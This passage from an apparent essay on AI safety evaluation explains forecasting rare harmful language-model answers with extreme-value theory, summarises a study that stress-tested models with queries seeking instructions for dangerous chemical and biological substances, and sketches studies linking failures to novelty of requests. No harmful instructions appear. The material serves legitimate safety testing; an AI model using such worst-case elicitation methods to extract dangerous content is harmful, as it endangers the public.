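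The estimate also describes the software in its current state. Fixing one defect can expose others that it had kept users from reaching. Likewise, a chatbot that refuses all questions on a subject may show few kinds of failure there until the developer relaxes the refusal and users begin to ask for details.

### Forecasting rare failures

Some failures are too rare to find by random grading. A model can give different answers to the same query, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each test query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that an answer shows a particular bad behaviour. A query that has produced only safe answers so far may still have a probability of 1 in 1,000. They then use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a larger set.

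The prediction relies on extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. The researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores:

ln(share of queries with at least this score) = *a* × score + *b*.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have probabilities of at least 0.001 and the riskiest 0.1% at least 0.01. Between these points, −ln *p* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On the fitted line, it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 queries would have a probability of about 0.05, and the worst of 100,000 about 0.13.

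Jones and colleagues tested this with model-written queries that sought instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a lognormal to all the queries. Some misses were so large that the average error, taken on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50.

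Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)<sup>100,000</sup>, or about 63%. None of these queries has to be unusual, so a rare failure is not necessarily a response to a rare kind of request.

The method can forecast only behaviour that somebody has already named and can detect. It also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues leave changes in that distribution to future work, so their results do not show how models behave on queries unlike those in the test.

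### Distance from the training data

If the argument from heavy tails is right, models should fail more often as requests get further from their training data. None of the failure studies above tests this. A request can be missing from the analyst's sample but common in the training data, since a sample of 10,000 requests is tiny compared with the text a model learns from. A request can also be in the sample but absent from the training data, if users began asking about its subject after training ended.

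A developer could test the prediction by finding the nearest training example to each request and comparing failure rates at different distances. It would be best to measure distance to the general training text and distance to the examples of desired behaviour separately, because the training text may include a great deal about tax law but no example of how to answer a user who wants to hide income. If failures depend mainly on distance to the examples of desired behaviour, the developer could add more of them. If neither distance predicts failure, the novelty of requests would be a poor guide to where the model needs improvement.

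### A study that could support the claim

A convincing study would begin with a random sample of requests from a full year, with dates and a way to tell which requests came from the same user. The developer would settle the rules, the topic clusters and the definition of failure before anyone looked at a second sample from the following months. Otherwise the later requests could influence the standard used to judge them.

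The analyst would draw requests at random from the second sample, within new clusters, familiar clusters and several bands of distance from the nearest training example. The analyst would oversample new clusters and weight the totals to correct for this. Raters who don't know which group a request came from would decide whether the guidance settles it, and other graders would judge the model's answer. Separating these tasks would let the analyst find covered requests that the model handles badly and uncovered ones that it handles well.

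The number of requests needed depends on how rare the unsettled ones are. The analyst needs about 2,300 independent requests from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 2%, and about 23,500 from each to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 0.1% and 0.2%. If three raters judged each request, the larger sample would require about 141,000 judgments across both groups. A language model could do the first screening, as long as people also checked a random sample of the requests it marked as settled.

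The most informative step would be for the developer to write a ruling for every unsettled kind of request found in the first sample, and for new raters to apply the expanded guidance to the second. The raters would also need to recheck some requests that the old rules settled, since a new ruling can contradict an old one. If the unsettled share fell from 0.6% to 0.05%, rules could cover most of the tail. If it fell only to 0.5%, most unsettled requests would be of kinds that did not appear in the first sample, and writing rulings one by one would close the gaps slowly.

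Even that result would not show that broad generalisation works better. To find out, the developer would have to train two versions of the same model, one mainly on detailed rules and cases and the other mainly on general principles, and compare their failures on kinds of request that neither had seen in training. The developer would also have to count severe failures separately and run tests that target them, because a version with fewer failures overall could still have more severe ones.
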